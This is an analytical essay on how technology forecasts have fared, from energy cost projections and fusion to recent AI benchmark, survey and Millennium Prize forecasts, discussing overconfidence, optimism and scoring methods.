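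Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether experts do better than simple formulas. They took forecasts for six energy technologies from various past years and compared them with costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from specialists, and the rest came from two rules. Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

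cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

If r is 20%, a roughly thousandfold increase in production, or ten doublings, brings the cost down to 11% of where it started.

The formulas' forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, but both underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Adding a few years to every expert's date, as the claim about beginners might suggest, would have made these forecasts worse.

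Experts' forecasts of wind power costs became more optimistic as they learned more. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a 2020 survey that followed one from 2015. Between the two, costs fell much faster than the experts had expected. The second survey's cost forecasts for 2050 were about half those of the first, mostly because of the recent falls and the further advances that experts now expected. The new forecasts may still be too cautious, since *Clean technology cost projections* notes that recent studies have found many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

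Experts may have seen that prices were falling but not dared to predict that the trend would continue. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy policy, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. He also warned that prices could stop falling. Adoption of renewable energy has been slower than one would expect from costs alone, so a correct cost forecast could still lead to a predicted date for widespread use that is too early.

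Two differences between solar panels and fusion reactors help explain why forecasts about them erred in opposite directions. Factories make millions of nearly identical panels, and each one is a chance to improve the process, while fusion researchers build a few enormous machines and may wait decades for the next. Solar panels also already worked, so forecasters had to predict only how much cheaper they would get, not whether and when they would work.

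Wright's law is of little use before a technology exists, because there are no past costs to extrapolate. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that expert opinion is often the only source of information at that stage. It may help to ask experts easier questions, as in a 2024 method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each unit must differ from the last, and researchers then use similar technologies to estimate how fast costs will fall. The projected ranges overlapped with actual costs 83–100% of the time for solar power, onshore wind power and concentrating solar plants.

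### Optimism and overconfidence

A forecaster is too optimistic if her dates are usually too early, and overconfident if her ranges are too narrow. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% range of 2030–2040 for a technology that arrives in 2055, and another gives 2060–2080 for one that arrives in 2045. If they usually miss like this, both are overconfident, but only the first is too optimistic. A third forecaster gives a median of 2030 and a range of 2025–2070 for a technology that arrives in 2050. Her median is too early, but her range includes the actual date.

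Researchers usually test for overconfidence by measuring interval coverage. They collect many 90% ranges and count how many contain the true answer. If far fewer than 90% do, the ranges are too narrow, whether the missed answers fall above or below them.

In the energy study, Meng and colleagues found that the formulas' ranges captured the 2019 costs better than the experts' ranges did. The experts had been both overconfident and too pessimistic. Their ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the formulas'.

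Kahn and Wiener were too confident that the innovations they listed would arrive. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that their 100 innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considered that they might have meant something weaker, but they also listed "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%. The innovations on the first list should therefore have had probabilities above 83%, but only about 45% came true. In older experiments, untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question were right 70–80% of the time.

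Agreement among experts does not remove the need to give a range of dates. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that after respondents to a later Japanese survey saw the first round's results, the range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics and the date moved two or three years later for about a fifth. Respondents had learned what other people thought but nothing new about the technology, so the narrower range shows only that they agreed more.

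Forecasters can set better ranges by basing them on how far similar forecasts have missed before. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) did this when it extended the trend in the cost of electricity from home solar panels. It forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

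An overconfident forecaster should widen her range of dates rather than simply predict a later one. If she expects a technology within five years, widening the range will mostly add later years, because there are few earlier years to add. If she expects it in fifty years, she should usually add years on both sides.

### The short run and the long run

According to Amara's law, a popular saying named after the American futurist Roy Amara, people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Applied to dates, this would mean that forecasts for the near future are too early and those for the distant future are too late.

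The scored forecasts do not follow this pattern. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead and mostly predicted dates that were too early. Kurzweil's predictions for 20 years ahead did worse than those for 10, the reverse of what the law suggests. Solar forecasters underestimated progress even within a decade. The best support for the law comes from Japan's life-science topics, many of which arrived, at least in part, sooner than experts expected. But in energy and space, only one or two of the distant topics arrived early.

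The kind of technology predicts the direction of a forecast's error better than the forecast's length does. Roy Amara claimed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His law is about effects rather than dates, and a technology can arrive late and still change more than anyone expected. The law is hard to refute, because anyone who sees no large effect can say that the long run has not come yet.

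### Forgotten and unfinished forecasts

Fusion and self-driving cars are famous cases because they were late, so they don't show how often forecasts are too early. People forget most of the technologies that arrived sooner than forecast. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later Google revealed that its cars were driving on public roads. Successes can also mislead. Kott and Perconti note that the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 as highly accurate, but the two knew of no study that had counted how many came true.

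The Japanese surveys and Kahn and Wiener's list are better evidence, because the forecasters fixed the whole list before anyone knew the results. But the lists leave out whatever nobody thought to ask about. Japan's early surveys included many services that people now use over the internet, such as booking travel and shopping, but none named the internet. Kott and Perconti consider it a serious limitation of their own study and of the field that nobody counts the technologies forecasters missed.

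Forecasts that are still open when someone scores them cause a different problem. Suppose experts predict that ten technologies will arrive in 2010. By 2020 six have arrived, on average in 2009, and four have not. Judged by the six, the experts were a year too late. But even if the other four all arrive in 2021, the average for all ten will be

(6 × 2009 + 4 × 2021) / 10 = 2013.8

The experts would then have been almost four years too early, and the error grows as long as any of the four remains unfinished. Researchers who measure errors only for technologies that have arrived will therefore make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Counting how many arrived by the predicted date avoids this bias, but it treats a technology that came a year late the same as one that never came. Yokoo did not compare predicted with actual years because it was often hard to say exactly when a technology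 had arrived.

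## How recent AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can check predicted dates for strong AI yet, but many narrower AI forecasts since 2016 have reached their target dates. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI systems' abilities, above all in mathematics. The best-known forecasts whose dates proved too early were mostly about how AI would change people's work.

### The milestones of the 2016 survey

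The researchers who answered the 2016 survey also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023) compared their median dates with what had happened and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He counted six tasks as early and six as late or overdue. By the dates he lists, six were early and eight were late or overdue, though three of those eight were late by a year or less.

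The table shows some of the tasks, with the dates that a new sample of researchers gave in 2022:

| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
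| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the top students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Of the 32 median dates from 2016, 28 fell in 2026 or earlier. If the researchers' estimates were good, at least half of those 28 tasks should be done by now. In 2023, Alexander listed 11 of them as done. AI systems can now also translate as well as a fluent amateur and read aloud in a voice that passes for human. A lenient judge would add several more, such as phone banking and imitating pop songs, so these dates look about right as a group.

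Some of the forecasts for overdue tasks may still have been right. The researchers predicted when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it tried, and few laboratories have a reason to work on a task like winning at Angry Birds.

The distant dates for mathematics were far too late. AI has proved theorems worthy of a top journal 40 years before the researchers' median date. The Putnam is an undergraduate competition, so the date of 2051 for it was also about 25 years too late.

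The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse on the near tasks. Alexander found nine tasks that AI had done by June 2023, all before the group's median dates. The group had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being done so early. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that any task on the list was still undone, but they did no better on five tasks that ChatGPT managed three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

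Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later. Eight of the nine dates moved later, and each of those changes made the forecast less accurate. Alexander suspects that people name a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away and middling ones five to ten, which happened to be much more accurate in 2016 than in 2022.

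### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions, so one can compare their errors. By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

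| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results are not independent, because they all depended on the same improvement in language models.

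By contrast, forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

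Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which these methods work well. Expecting little change therefore works well on most questions, but it probably made the superforecasters less accurate on AI.

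### A survey of forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most came through its newsletter and social media. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's progress than researchers in general. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, two of the organisations involved in the survey. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result.

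| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
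| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right on average, with one too high and two too low. The ranges were also reasonable. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of them contained the result, although only around a third of respondents gave a range.

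While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people it counts made their forecasts after the announcement, when part of the year's progress had already happened. They seem to have overreacted slightly. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards.

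The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The form gave an outdated starting figure; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasters also underestimated the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this risk to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training.

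### Todd's comparison

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. He found that AI experts had done better but were still too cautious, and he thought company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Most of Todd's numbers come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. The clearest case is FrontierMath, where the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected a score of 75% for 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

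Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast in every group, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability. It did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

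He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low scores. On the scale where progress had been steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so benchmark scores can rise quickly from almost zero to nearly full marks.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Todd chose the questions and scored himself, although he reports his failures. He didn't score company leaders on the questions that the panel answered. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. But taking three times as long as promised is a significant miss, and he worked out this rule after seeing the results.

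The timing also favours his conclusion. A record score can only rise, so in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. This could make underestimates look more common than they are, but the FrontierMath forecasts for 2030 were still too low, since AI systems passed them years early.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous unsolved problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers:

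| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% |

Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

AI solved the first of these problems about a year later. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, mathematicians at OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. The agents found that a solution can "blow up". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI and checked line by line by a computer.

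Some of the panel's low figures reflect the prize rules rather than doubt about AI. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize. Because of these requirements, Dan Mayland, interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

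The question may still not resolve as "yes" for 2027. LEAP requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, which does not necessarily mean awarding a prize. In September, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but also defended the institute's unhurried evaluation. If a prize is necessary, neither proof can count before late 2028.

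The median expert expected the proof too late, even allowing for the rules. If the forecast probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% around 2038. The institute waits at least two years before recognising a solution, and it took more than seven to recognise the only earlier one. Subtracting those delays puts the expected proof between about 2031 and 2036, five to ten years after the actual proof.

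A single event can show which forecaster came closer, but not that 20% was the wrong probability, since one in five events given that probability should happen. A common score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and lower is better. If the question for 2030 resolves as "yes", the median expert will score (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, Mayland will score 0.36, and someone who said 50% will score 0.25.

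Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. A different company solved one 20 months later. Panelists with low forecasts argued that current AI could apply known techniques but not invent new concepts, and that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. One of them cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Expertise in the mathematics gave people little basis for predicting how hard the problems would be for AI.

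Other forecasters were no closer. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a problem of this kind. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which opened in October 2024, had a median forecast of December 2035 from only 17 people. That question was stricter because it required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

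### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Hinton's forecast as one of four misses among the five forecasts settled by September 2026. In the other three misses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters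 had given a 2.3% chance.

The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. When a bold prediction has a near deadline, its date can easily be too early but can hardly be too late.

The test of Hinton's forecast was also about jobs, although he had talked about how well AI would read scans. AI could read scans better than radiologists while hospitals kept hiring them, because radiologists do other work, demand for scans can grow, and someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Tichy thought experts underestimate this kind of difficulty, and Hinton seems to be a good example.

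Some economic effects have exceeded forecasts, however. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, even though its authors estimate that overall progress ran at only 70–90% of the pace in its scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

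Total output and employment had changed little by October 2026, as Todd and most other forecasters had expected. AI companies' revenue can grow quickly with little effect on the whole economy because it started from a low base. A forecaster could therefore underestimate benchmark results and sales while overestimating the effect on jobs in the same year.

### Whether knowledge or skill helped

Knowing about AI seems to have helped forecasters somewhat in predicting benchmark results. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. LEAP's experts predicted FrontierMath results more accurately than the public did. On the Millennium problems, though, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave almost the same probability for 2030, 20.4% and 20.5%.

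The experts may have done better in the tournament because they expected faster progress, not because they knew more. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slow and their errors were larger. People who work on a technology may expect more of it, which makes them more accurate only when it does well. Publishing at a leading AI conference did not guarantee knowledge of the field, since the respondents of 2022 gave future dates for things that AI had already done.

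General forecasting skill has helped less with AI than with other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI, which measured how much the site's forecasts improved on Laplace's rule of succession. Scores improved by 1.25 on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. Alexander notes that the AI questions may just have been harder.

Short-run accuracy also hasn't shown whose dates for strong AI are better. The AI Futures Project says the AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which would naively suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).
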